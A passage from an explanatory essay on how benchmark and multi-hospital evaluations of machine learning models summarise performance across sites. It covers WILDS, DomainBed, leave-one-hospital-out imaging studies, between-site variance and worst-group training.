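On Amazon, accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally good for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th-percentile reviewer's accuracy at 65.4%. The actual figure is 53.8%, so chance doesn't explain all of the variation.

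These numbers allow a rough estimate of τ. In a normal distribution, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the 18.1-point gap between them implies a standard deviation of about 14 points among the observed accuracies. The chance error with 75 reviews is about 5 points, so τ is √(14² − 5²), or about 13. By the clinical method, accuracy for 95% of new reviewers would lie between roughly 46% and 98%. The 12% accuracy for one reviewer suggests that the real distribution has a longer lower tail than a normal one.

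WILDS lists gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance of 18.1 points for Amazon and 36.2 points for CivilComments. In each case, both figures come from the same test set and the "in-distribution" one is the average, so the gap is between two summaries of the same predictions. On Amazon, the gap between reviewers in the training data and new reviewers is much smaller. Average accuracy was 74.7% and 71.9%, respectively, and 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3% and 53.8%. Most of the 18.1 points comes from differences among reviewers, whether or not the model had seen them before.

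PovertyMap's overall correlation has the same problem as pooled AUROCs. In new countries, the overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.78, higher than both the urban correlation of 0.59 and the rural correlation of 0.46. Urban areas are richer than rural areas, so a model that only told them apart would have a moderate overall correlation. For an aid agency choosing among villages, the rural correlation is the relevant one.

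In FMoW, the region with the lowest accuracy changed from Europe to Africa. On images from before 2013, the standard model classified 58.4% of European images correctly, the lowest of any region, and 69.1% of African images, more than in Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in the other regions. A worst-region score from the earlier period would have been Europe's accuracy, so it would not have indicated the later drop in Africa.

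### DomainBed and its average of averages

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced, is a set of seven image classification datasets with three to six domains each. In some datasets the domains are styles, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. In others they are camera locations or photo collections. The procedure resembles leave-one-hospital-out evaluation:

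1. Hide one domain and train on the others, trying 20 random choices of training settings.
2. Pick one of the 20 models by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
3. Repeat this for every domain and average the accuracies, which gives one figure per dataset.
4. Run the whole study three times with fresh random choices, and report the mean and its standard error.
5. Average the seven dataset figures to get the last column of the results table, "Avg".

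Each domain counts equally within its dataset, and each dataset counts equally in the last column, regardless of how likely a model is to be used on such data. Each of the three domains in Colored MNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits, therefore has a weight of 1/21, while each of the six styles in DomainNet, a set of everyday images, has a weight of 1/42.

Each domain in Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by one of six angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared an earlier method by Ilse and colleagues with empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that reduces the average error over all training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent at each hidden angle.

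| Hidden angle | Ilse and colleagues | ERM | ERM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 93.5 | 95.6 | 2.1 |
| 15° | 99.3 | 99.0 | −0.3 |
| 30° | 99.1 | 98.9 | −0.2 |
| 45° | 99.2 | 99.1 | −0.1 |
| 60° | 99.3 | 99.0 | −0.3 |
| 75° | 93.0 | 96.7 | 3.7 |
| Average | 97.2 | 98.0 | 0.8 |

ERM's average is 0.8 points higher, entirely because of its results at 0° and 75°, and it is slightly worse at the four middle angles. At a middle angle, the training data include digits turned a little less and a little more, so the model can interpolate, whereas at either end it has to extrapolate. The domains are therefore not exchangeable, since their order carries information. For someone whose digits are turned by 90°, the results at the two ends are more relevant than the average of 98.0%, though even those may overstate the accuracy to expect.

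The same comparison on three other datasets shows that the average and the worst domain can favour different methods.

| Dataset | Average, earlier method | Average, ERM | Lowest domain, earlier method | Lowest domain, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| PACS (four image styles) | 84.5 | 85.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 75.9 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
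| Office-Home (four image styles) | 65.5 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 53.4 |

ERM has the higher average on all four datasets, but the lower worst-domain score on PACS and VLCS. The difference is too small to matter much on PACS, but it is more than four points on VLCS.

A ranking can also depend on one dataset in the second round of averaging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried several rules for choosing among the 20 models. Under one, they chose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. Under another, they held out each training domain in turn and chose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers ERM's overall average from 67.0% to 63.8%, and about four-fifths of that drop comes from Colored MNIST. Under the second rule, MMD, a method that encourages a network to represent all domains alike,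 leads ERM by 64.7% to 63.8%. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would be slightly ahead, by 68.7% to 68.4%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that the second rule assumes training and test domains come from a common distribution over domains. This is essentially the assumption behind the clinical random-effects model. However, their stated goal is to maximize expected performance under that distribution. Expected performance corresponds to μ, and they have no equivalent of τ.

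### The figure in parentheses is not τ

Benchmark tables usually print a measure of spread beside each score, such as 71.9 (0.1) or 77.4 ± 0.3. In WILDS it is nearly always the standard deviation over repeated training runs, which differ in the random starting point of the network and the order of the training examples. In DomainBed it is the standard error over the three repeats of the study, so a standard error of 0.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5. A clinical reader could easily mistake these measures for the variation between sites.

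A small extension of the two-level model shows why these figures cannot stand in for τ. Ignoring chance errors in the test, write the score of training run r at site k as

score = μ + uₖ + vᵣ + wᵣₖ

where uₖ is the site's departure from the mean, vᵣ is the effect of the run at all sites, and wᵣₖ is the effect of the run at that site only. Averaging over K sites gives μ + ū + vᵣ + w̄ᵣ for run r. The term ū is the same in every run, because every run uses the same sites. The variance over runs is therefore σᵥ² + σ_w²/K, and τ² does not appear in it. Scores could range from 20% to 95% between sites and still give almost the same average in every run.

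| Result for the standard model | Average score | Standard deviation over runs | Standard deviation over sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, reviewers | 71.9 | 0.1 | about 13 |
| FMoW, regions | 53.0 | 0.6 | 11 |
| VLCS, photo collections | 77.4 | about 0.5 | 15 |
| Office-Home, image styles | 67.5 | about 0.9 | 12 |

The last column gives the estimate of τ above for Amazon and the plain standard deviation of the published domain scores for the others. Accuracy on three of the four VLCS photo collections tested was at least five points away from 77.4%, whereas a τ of 0.5 would imply that accuracy on a new collection should be within about a point of that figure.

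A prediction interval would not be useful for VLCS. With four domains and a standard deviation of 15 points, the clinical formula gives a range of about 70 points on either side of the mean. Four photo collections chosen by researchers are too few, and too far from a random sample, to support any forecast for a fifth. Some WILDS datasets have enough domains for the calculation, including iWildCam, Amazon and Py150. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so its reported spread can only describe variation between training runs.

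PovertyMap is an exception in WILDS. Its 0.45 (0.06) is a mean and standard deviation over five splits of the data, each with a different group of four or five unseen countries. The spread therefore partly reflects differences between countries, though single countries would vary more than groups of them. Koh and colleagues caution that this makes comparisons between methods look noisier than they are. Variation between countries makes it harder to rank methods, but a government needs to know about it when deciding whether to trust the map of its own country.

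### A benchmark that models its datasets

Some benchmark researchers now use random effects themselves. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compared ten methods for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. They used 49 datasets and three criteria for choosing each model's settings, 1,470 experiments in all. Instead of relying on average scores, they fitted a model of the form

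score = overall mean + method + criterion + dataset features + interactions + uₖ

where the features include the number of records and the share of people for whom the event was never observed. The interactions let a method do relatively better on, say, large datasets. The remaining term uₖ is a random effect for dataset k, normally distributed with mean zero, just like a hospital's departure from the mean in a clinical meta-analysis.

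One benefit of a random effect is a fairer comparison when results are missing. About 50 combinations of dataset and method failed under each criterion, often because the method ran out of time or memory. A plain average leaves these out, which would favor a method that failed on datasets where all methods score badly. A random effect lets the model adjust for how hard the remaining datasets are.

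The results also show how much scores depend on the dataset. For the C-index, a version of the C statistic for survival times, the random effects of datasets explained 67.4% of the variance, while methods, criteria and measured dataset features together explained 23%. For a measure of calibration, those three together explained 70.9%. Dening and colleagues conclude that discrimination is largely a property of the data and calibration a property of the model. The claim about calibration goes too far, because the 70.9% includes dataset features. They also found that calibration scores improve artificially when the event is unobserved for many people.

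This is not yet a forecast for a new hospital. The datasets cover medicine, engineering and finance, and Dening and colleagues trained and tested separate models within each dataset. Their random effect describes how much difficulty varies between prediction tasks, whereas the clinical τ describes how much one model's performance varies between places that use it for the same task. The same statistical method would work on a benchmark with many hospitals, but this estimate would not apply there.

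### The case for one number and the case against

Benchmark designers have good reasons to want a single ranking score. Before DomainBed, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe, researchers tested new methods on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing settings. Any of these differences could make a method look better than it was. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods under identical conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. That would have been much harder to see in a few hundred separate domain scores. A score fixed in advance also stops researchers from picking the domain where their method wins.

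When two methods are tested on the same sites, subtracting one's score from the other's largely cancels out each site's difficulty. On Office-Home, ERM's accuracy varied between domains with a standard deviation of 12 points, but its lead over the earlier method was 3.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 1.3 points, a standard deviation of 1.1. Four domains can therefore give decent evidence about which method is better, but almost none about how accurate either would be in a fifth. Differences between sites do not always cancel this well, and on VLCS the lead ranged from −4.3 to 5.3 points, so the average lead of 1.5 points is weak evidence that ERM is better.

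A small difference in an official score can also arise because the score changes in large steps. On the Amazon dataset, one test review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points. At the 10th percentile, the standard model scored 53.8% and a model trained to protect the worst groups scored 53.3%. These scores are consistent with three runs in which the reviewer at the 10th percentile had 40, 40 and 41 correct predictions from the standard model and 40 each time from the other, so the ranking may depend on one review in one run.

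Dening and colleagues object to global rankings on broader grounds. The method DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and first on larger ones. Its overall rank depends on how many small datasets the benchmark contains, so they regard such rankings as "a description of the benchmark corpus". They recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of dataset. For a model used at many hospitals, the equivalent would be separate results for groups such as teaching hospitals and small rural ones.

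Readers who want to rank methods need a different summary of the experiments from readers who want to forecast performance at a new site, and a benchmark could publish both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already report accuracy for every domain in an appendix, and Koh and colleagues do the same for the wheat sessions, world regions and demographic groups. Reporting the standard deviation across sites as well as across runs would require no further training or testing.

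## What do leave-one-hospital-out imaging studies show?

Researchers use leave-one-hospital-out evaluation to estimate how a model will perform at an unfamiliar hospital. They train the model on data from all but one hospital, test it on the hospital left out, and repeat this for every hospital. The method suits medical imaging because scanners, tissue stains and patients differ between hospitals.

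### The procedure

With K hospitals, the steps are:

1. Set aside all the data from one hospital.
2. Train a model on the other K − 1 hospitals. Use only their data to choose its settings and to decide when to stop training.
3. Test the model on the hospital left out, and record the score.
4. Repeat until every hospital has been the test hospital once. This produces K models and K scores.
5. If training has a random element, as it does for neural networks, repeat everything with several random seeds and average the scores for each hospital.
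6. Train the model for release on all K hospitals.

The rule in step 2 is easy to break. In *Mitosis detection in domain shift scenarios*, Percannella et al. (2025) trained networks to find dividing cells in tumour slides from seven domains, leaving out one domain at a time. They used the omitted domain both to choose which version of each network to keep and to test that version, so their scores are probably a little too high. *A multi-task neural network for atypical mitosis recognition under domain shift* (2025) describes a stricter version that uses five domains for training, a sixth for choosing the network and a seventh for testing.

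### What the scores estimate

Each of the K scores comes from a different model trained on K − 1 hospitals, whereas the model that hospitals will eventually use is trained on all K. The average score estimates how well the training method works at a new hospital when it has K − 1 hospitals to learn from. Training on more hospitals usually helps, so the average slightly underestimates the final model's performance. The difference matters most when K is small. With three hospitals, for example, each tested model has learned from only two.

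The scores also depend on one another, because any two models share K − 2 of their K − 1 training hospitals, or three out of four when K is 5. Each hospital is also used for testing in one run and for training in all the other runs.

To see how this can affect an average, suppose a very simple model predicts that the disease rate at a new hospital will equal the mean rate at the hospitals it was trained on.

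| Hospital left out | True rate | Predicted rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | +25 points |
| 2 | 20% | 32.5% | +12.5 points |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 27.5% | −12.5 points |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | −25 points |

The average error is zero, and it would be zero for any other set of rates. If pₖ is the rate at hospital k and p̄ is the mean of all K rates, the error at hospital k is

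K/(K − 1) × (p̄ − pₖ)

and these differences always sum to zero. A report of the average error alone would suggest perfect calibration for a model that is wrong by 25 points at two hospitals out of five.

The spread of the errors is much more useful. Their root mean square is 17.7 points. If a sixth hospital came from the same pool, the expected root mean square error for a model trained on all five would be τ√(1 + 1/5), or 17.3 points, with τ estimated by the standard deviation of the five rates.

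Accuracy and AUROC do not cancel out in this way, but the K tests still overlap, so their results are not independent. The clinical prediction interval assumes independence, so it is only approximate for this design.

### Five Dutch hospitals, one of them tested

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, uses a fixed split instead of rotating which hospital is held out. It contains ten slides from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, cut into about 450,000 patches, half of which show tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data. Koh and colleagues use the fourth, the validation hospital, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they test on the fifth. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs, for ordinary training (ERM) and three methods meant to help models perform better at new sites.

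| Training method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL: represent all hospitals alike | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM: find features that work the same way at every hospital | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO: focus on the hospital with the largest error | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |

ERM has the lowest accuracy at the validation hospital and the highest at the test hospital. The differences at the validation hospital are too small to mean much, but CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points at the test hospital is well beyond run-to-run noise. Someone choosing a method by its results at the fourth (validation) hospital would have seen no sign of this deficit.

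For ERM, the three figures in the table have different biases.

- **93.2% is too high for new patients at the training hospitals.** The patches come from the same 30 slides as the training data. The drop to 70.3% is therefore partly due to moving to new slides, and would not all disappear if the new slides came from a familiar hospital.
- **84.9% is too high for a typical new hospital.** Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy at this hospital was at its highest.
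- **70.3% is probably too low for a typical new hospital.** They chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

The hospitals are therefore not exchangeable, and neither 84.9% nor 70.3% is a fair estimate of μ, the mean over hospitals. Koh and colleagues similarly warn that a test at a single new hospital may not be enough.

Results at the test hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the results were normally distributed, about a third of runs would score below 64% or above 77%. The standard deviation at the validation hospital was 3.1 points, partly because the researchers stopped training when results at that hospital were best. Because of this variation, they ask anyone submitting results on Camelyon17 to run their method ten times, compared with three for the other datasets.

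The large number of patches makes the accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points for 85,054 test patches, but the patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a patient and a stain. If accuracy varied between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be about 3 points.

In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the added slide made up less than 2% of the training patches. They conclude that the drop came from the change of hospital and not from unusually difficult slides.

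*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun with the same type of network, in which the final version was chosen using data from the training hospitals only. Accuracy was 96.6% on unseen patches from those hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others. The validation hospital's figure was therefore at least six points below the earlier 84.9%, which suggests that the earlier choice of stopping point had raised it. The rerun used a single network trained for twice as long, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

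### What current pathology models reach

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on big image collections that can be adapted to many tasks. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight of them on the same five hospitals. Koyun left each network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output for 14,000 patches from one hospital, and tested the classifier at each of the other four. Repeating this with each hospital as the training site gives 20 pairs of training and test hospitals.

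With all the training labels, the mean AUROC over the 20 pairs ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model. These figures are not directly comparable with the older network's 70.3%, which is an accuracy. But the newer classifiers learned from one hospital instead of three, and the best of them still rank patches almost perfectly.

Koyun also measured calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Averaged over models, its standard deviation across test hospitals was 0.043, compared with 0.008 for AUROC. Adjusting the probabilities with data from the training hospital alone made calibration at the new hospital worse in 16% of cases.

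The 20 pairs provide less information than 20 hospitals would, because each of the five hospitals appears in eight pairs, four times as the training site and four times as the test site. A sixth hospital with an unusual scanner could differ from all five.

### Chest X-rays from four sources

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained on two US collections with about 441,000 images in total, used a third US collection to choose settings, and tested on PadChest, the only non-US collection. Like Koh and colleagues, they did not rotate the test site. They picked PadChest partly because earlier research had found that models transferred to it worst.

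| Task | Trained on US collections | Trained on PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.718 | 0.841 |
| Eight diagnoses, average | 0.862 | 0.894 |

These are AUROCs on PadChest, with settings chosen on the training collections. Moving to a new site lowers the AUROC by 0.12 for pneumonia but by only 0.03 for the average over eight diagnoses, so an average over several diseases is not a reliable guide for a hospital interested in one. When the researchers chose settings on the third US collection, the pneumonia AUROC was 0.697 instead of 0.718, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.05 over their five repeats.

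They also predicted deaths in intensive care across regions of the United States, and tested on the South because its patients' demographics seemed the most distinct. The model trained elsewhere had an AUROC of 0.879 on the South, slightly above the 0.852 of a model trained on the South's own data. The most distinctive-looking site was hard for models in Camelyon17 but not in this test, so how distinctive a site looks is an unreliable guide to where a model will fail.

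Zhang and colleagues define the goal of their field as minimizing error at the worst of all possible sites. A test at one site shows only that the worst-case error is at least as high as the error there. PadChest is a sensible choice for finding a weakness, but the between-site variance τ² cannot be estimated from a single score.

### Sending one finished model to many sites

In another design, researchers finish a model first and then test it at many hospitals, which avoids the problem of testing K models that nobody will use. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind from the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers evaluated 41 models on data from 32 institutions, at least 24 of which had supplied no training data. The models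 ran at the hospitals, so hospitals could take part without releasing their patients' scans.

The models did well on average and at many of the institutions, but their performance dropped at others. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current algorithms may not be robust enough for widespread use unless each institution adapts them. Even the top-ranked model, with a good average, failed on some individual scans, so a hospital has to consider variation between patients as well as between sites. The paper's chart of results by site omits sites with fewer than 40 cases, which excludes scores that are mostly chance but also leaves out results from small hospitals.

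The main measure in this challenge is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a review, reports that the best method in the 2024 edition averaged 0.73, 0.76 and 0.75 for three parts of the tumour. These averages do not show how much scores differed between sites.

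Results from the MIDOG 2025 challenge show how much performance can vary across domains behind an overall score. Competitors had to find dividing cells in 12 types of tumour, so the domains are tumour types, not hospitals. The score is F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. *Team Westwood Solution for MIDOG 2025 Challenge* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the team's F1 for each tumour type.

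| Summary of the final test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.697 |
| Mean of the 12 tumour types | 0.637 |
| Highest type | 0.799 |
| Lowest type | 0.387 |
| Standard deviation over types | 0.144 |

Nine of the 12 tumour types scored between 0.65 and 0.80, and the other three scored between 0.39 and 0.42. The mean falls in the gap between these two groups. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put nearly half of the types in that gap, so the full list of scores is more useful here than either statistic.

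The three low scores were hard to foresee from an earlier round of the challenge, in which the same team's entry had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.80 on four tumour types. Applying the clinical formula to these four scores gives a 95% prediction interval with a lower end of about 0.45, and three of the 12 final scores were below that. If the interval were accurate and the new tumour types came from the same pool, fewer than one of the 12 would be expected to fall outside it. The final test also included difficult regions of tissue, where the entry scored only 0.53, so a change in the mix of regions may have contributed to the low scores.

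The competition ranking depends on much smaller differences than those between tumours. Xu et al. finished seventh with an overall F1 about 0.009 above the organisers' baseline, while their entry's scores for different tumours differed by up to 0.41. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), the challenge's results paper, reports a median F1 and interquartile range for each tumour type.

### Depression scans from four hospitals

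Some newer papers report the spread between sites. Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *M2LG-DG*, trained a network to recognise major depression from brain scans and basic facts such as age and education. Their data covered 2,269 people at 22 sites in China. They tested on four of these sites, one at a time, training on the other 21 each time. They chose the four by number of participants before training any model, so they could not pick sites where their method did well.

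| Site left out | Participants | AUROC (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 9 | 100 | 75.8 | 46.4 | 85.2 | 65.8 |
| Site 15 | 100 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Site 20 | 533 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| Site 21 | 156 | 63.5 | 75.1 | 37.7 | 58.3 |
| Mean of sites | | 69.5 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Standard deviation over sites | | 5.1 | 12.6 | 19.5 | 3.6 |

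Sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. Accuracy looks stable across sites, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, because missed cases and false alarms partly cancel in the accuracy figure. But the model makes very different mistakes at different sites. It misses more than half of the people with depression at Site 9 and wrongly flags 62% of the people without it at Site 21.

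Sites with high sensitivity have low specificity, which suggests that the model's scores are higher overall at some sites than at others. A single cut-off then flags too many people at some sites and too few at others. The same problem occurred with alert thresholds for the Epic sepsis model.

Hasan and colleagues state that the standard deviations beside their overall averages describe variation across target sites, and they report variation across random seeds separately for each site. Many benchmark tables don't make clear which variation they report. Even so, the standard deviation across sites is not τ, because it also includes the chance error in each site's score.

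Chance accounts for much of the spread in AUROC. If half the participants at each site had depression, the standard error would be about 5 points at the sites with 100 people, 4 at Site 21 and 2 at Site 20. Subtracting the average chance variance from 5.1² leaves a τ of about 2.5 points, half the published figure, though four sites are too few to estimate it well. For specificity, a similar subtraction that also removes the variation between training runs leaves about 18 of the 19.5 points. The model may rank patients about equally well across hospitals, but the effect of its cut-off varies widely.

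The comparison with other methods is much more precise than the forecast for a new hospital. At all four sites, the network's AUROC was 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than that of its closest competitor. Hasan and colleagues find this difference statistically significant, treating the four sites as independent observations. These observations are not fully independent, because any two of the four models shared 20 of their 21 training sites.

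### Holding out groups of autism sites

Leaving out one site at a time requires one training run per site. Fuentes and Patterson (2026), in *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation*, needed fewer runs because they left out groups of sites. They divided 20 autism imaging sites, with 860 participants, into five groups and left out one group at a time, which took five training runs. Each model was still tested only on sites that were new to it. However, it was trained on an average of 16 sites instead of 19, so it is less similar to a final model trained on all 20.

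The sites had between 8 and 172 participants. Eight people are too few for a useful AUROC, so the researchers pooled all the predictions and reported an AUROC of 0.647. As with other pooled AUROCs, the AUROC within a typical site could be higher or lower. Some of the pairs of participants used to calculate this one also have scores from different models.

Hasan and colleagues also tested their method on scans from this autism collection, but left out only two sites, which they again chose by size. The AUROCs were 0.692 and 0.741, which average 0.717. Because both the models and the test sites differ, the gap between 0.717 and 0.647 does not show that one method is better.

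Fuentes and Patterson were mainly interested in the quality of the predicted probabilities, which they measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for autism, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. At new sites, a model using detailed brain connections scored 0.256, and a combined model that added broader brain measures and facts about each participant scored 0.243. Giving everyone a probability of 46%, the share of participants with autism, would score 0.249, so the first model did worse than this constant guess and the combined model did only slightly better.

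The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.009 to 0.016. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling participants from the same 20 sites, and they state that it describes uncertainty conditional on those sites. Resampling whole sites would be more useful to a new hospital because the interval would also reflect uncertainty from which sites happened to be in the study.

Of the two models, the combined one had the lower Brier score at 18 of the 20 sites. If each site were an independent coin toss, the chance of 18 or more would be about 1 in 5,000. Sites in the same group share a model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but the improvement clearly did not come from one or two large hospitals. A new site would probably benefit from the combined model too, although two of the 20 did not.

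## What does the worst site, or a low quantile, say about the next site?

A worst-domain score describes the tested sites. To use it to judge how poorly a model might perform at another hospital, we need to know how likely a new site is to score even lower. If the new site and the tested ones are exchangeable, that probability depends only on the number of tested sites.

### The chance that the next site is worse

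Suppose a finished model has scores from K sites and a new hospital is about to test it. Exchangeability means that all orderings of the K + 1 scores are equally likely. Ignoring ties, exactly one site has the lowest score, and each site has the same chance of being that one. Therefore

P(new site scores below the worst of the K) = 1/(K + 1)

With five tested sites the chance is 1/6, or 17%. It falls to 5% with 19 sites and to 1% with 99. This result does not assume a normal distribution or require an estimate of τ², and it holds for accuracy, AUROC or any other score. More generally, the new site scores below the jth lowest of the K with probability j/(K + 1). With 99 sites, a new site has a 10% chance of scoring below the tenth lowest.

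These chances are averages over all the sets of sites that a study might have drawn. A particular set of 19 may contain no weak sites, and then far more than 5% of future sites will score below its minimum. The chance that none of 19 random sites is among the weakest 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of future sites will score below the worst tested one, a study needs 59 sites.

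The result also does not show how far below the minimum a new site might fall. In the earlier round of the MIDOG challenge, the lowest of the team's four F1 scores was 0.69. By the rank argument, two or three of the 12 tumour types in the final test should have scored lower, and at least three did. But those three scored about 0.4, and the size of that drop could not have been predicted from the ranking of the four earlier scores.

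### Two defects of the minimum

The minimum has two defects. It tends to fall as a study adds sites, even if the model stays the same, and it partly reflects chance. The table shows both for a model with a mean accuracy of 85%. In the third column, true accuracy varies between sites with a τ of 5 points, and each site has very many patients. In the last column, true accuracy is 85% everywhere, and each site has 100 patients.

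| Sites tested | Chance that the next site is lower | Expected minimum, real variation only | Expected minimum, chance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Worst-domain scores are therefore not comparable between studies that test different numbers of sites. The same model could have a minimum of 79% over five sites and 72.5% over 100. A developer who wants a high worst-domain score also has a reason to test at few sites. The site average and the 10th percentile, by contrast, approach fixed values as the number of sites grows.

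In the last column, ten equally good sites have an expected minimum of 79.5%, and a reader could easily mistake the lowest-scoring one for a problem hospital. The expected minimum is always at or below the true minimum, because the lowest observed score can be no higher than the observed score of the truly worst site, which is correct on average. Testing the lowest-scoring site again on fresh patients gives an estimate without this downward bias.

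*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same problem in measures of how unequally a model treats groups, such as the gap between the best and worst group. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Their correction, taken from meta-analysis, subtracts the average chance variance from the variance of the group scores, as clinical statisticians do to estimate τ².

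Resampling the data to get an interval makes the bias worse, because it adds a second layer of chance variation. In simulations with 100 equally good groups of 50 people, nominal 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the chance variance once did not help, but correcting for both layers raised coverage to 99.7%. On census data, Lum and colleagues found apparently clear differences between racial and age groups in a model's true positive rate, but after the full correction the data were compatible with no difference.

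### Training for the worst case

Some machine learning researchers report the worst group's error and also train models to make it as small as possible, a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, justify this goal with the reasoning behind the worst-group scores in WILDS: if future data are a mixture of the known groups, the overall error cannot exceed the largest group error.

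A large neural network can fit every training example perfectly, which makes the training error close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO with almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. The table compares ordinary training (ERM), run until the network fits its training data, with group DRO stopped early.

| Task | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
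|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: tell water birds from land birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA: recognize blond hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: decide whether two sentences agree | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 47 points, and average accuracy fell by one to four. In Waterbirds, the network had learned to rely on the background, because the training images usually showed water birds on water and land birds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land.

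In all three tasks, the test groups also appear in the training data, so these gains may not carry over to a new hospital. Models can be trained to protect against a wider set of distributions, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can make them overly pessimistic and tuned to implausible cases.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that it is impossible to optimize worst-case performance over all possible sites without limiting how sites can differ. For any model, we can imagine a hospital where the same images have the opposite diagnoses. Every accurate model would do terribly at such a hospital, so we could not use the worst case to tell a good model from a useless one.

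### When the worst group is the right target

These objections matter much less when the groups are known and fixed. Suppose a health authority runs five hospitals and will use one model in all of them. It doesn't need to predict how the model will perform at a new hospital, but it is responsible for how well the model works for patients at the weakest site, which the worst-domain score measures. Each site still needs enough patients to keep chance error small.

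*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about demographic groups. It compares minimizing the largest group error with the more common goal of equalizing the errors. If the best model with equal errors is wrong for 20% of every group, a model that minimizes the largest error is wrong for at most 20% of any group, so no group is worse off and some may be better off. Equalizing errors can mean making predictions worse for one group without helping any other.

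Their algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to groups with high error and refits the model. A second version minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. The second version suits a hospital network that has already set a minimum acceptable performance, because raising accuracy above that minimum at the weakest site may lower it too much at other sites. Diana and colleagues also show that the smallest group largely determines how well the training result carries over to new data from the same groups.

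The worst group's result alone is an incomplete target. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that several models can have the same largest group error but very different errors on the other groups. It proposes choosing among them by the second-largest error, then the third, and so on. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that a group average can hide the worst-off individuals if their group is doing well overall. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a review, found mixed experimental results on whether raising the minimum reduces differences between groups.

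### Quantile risk minimization

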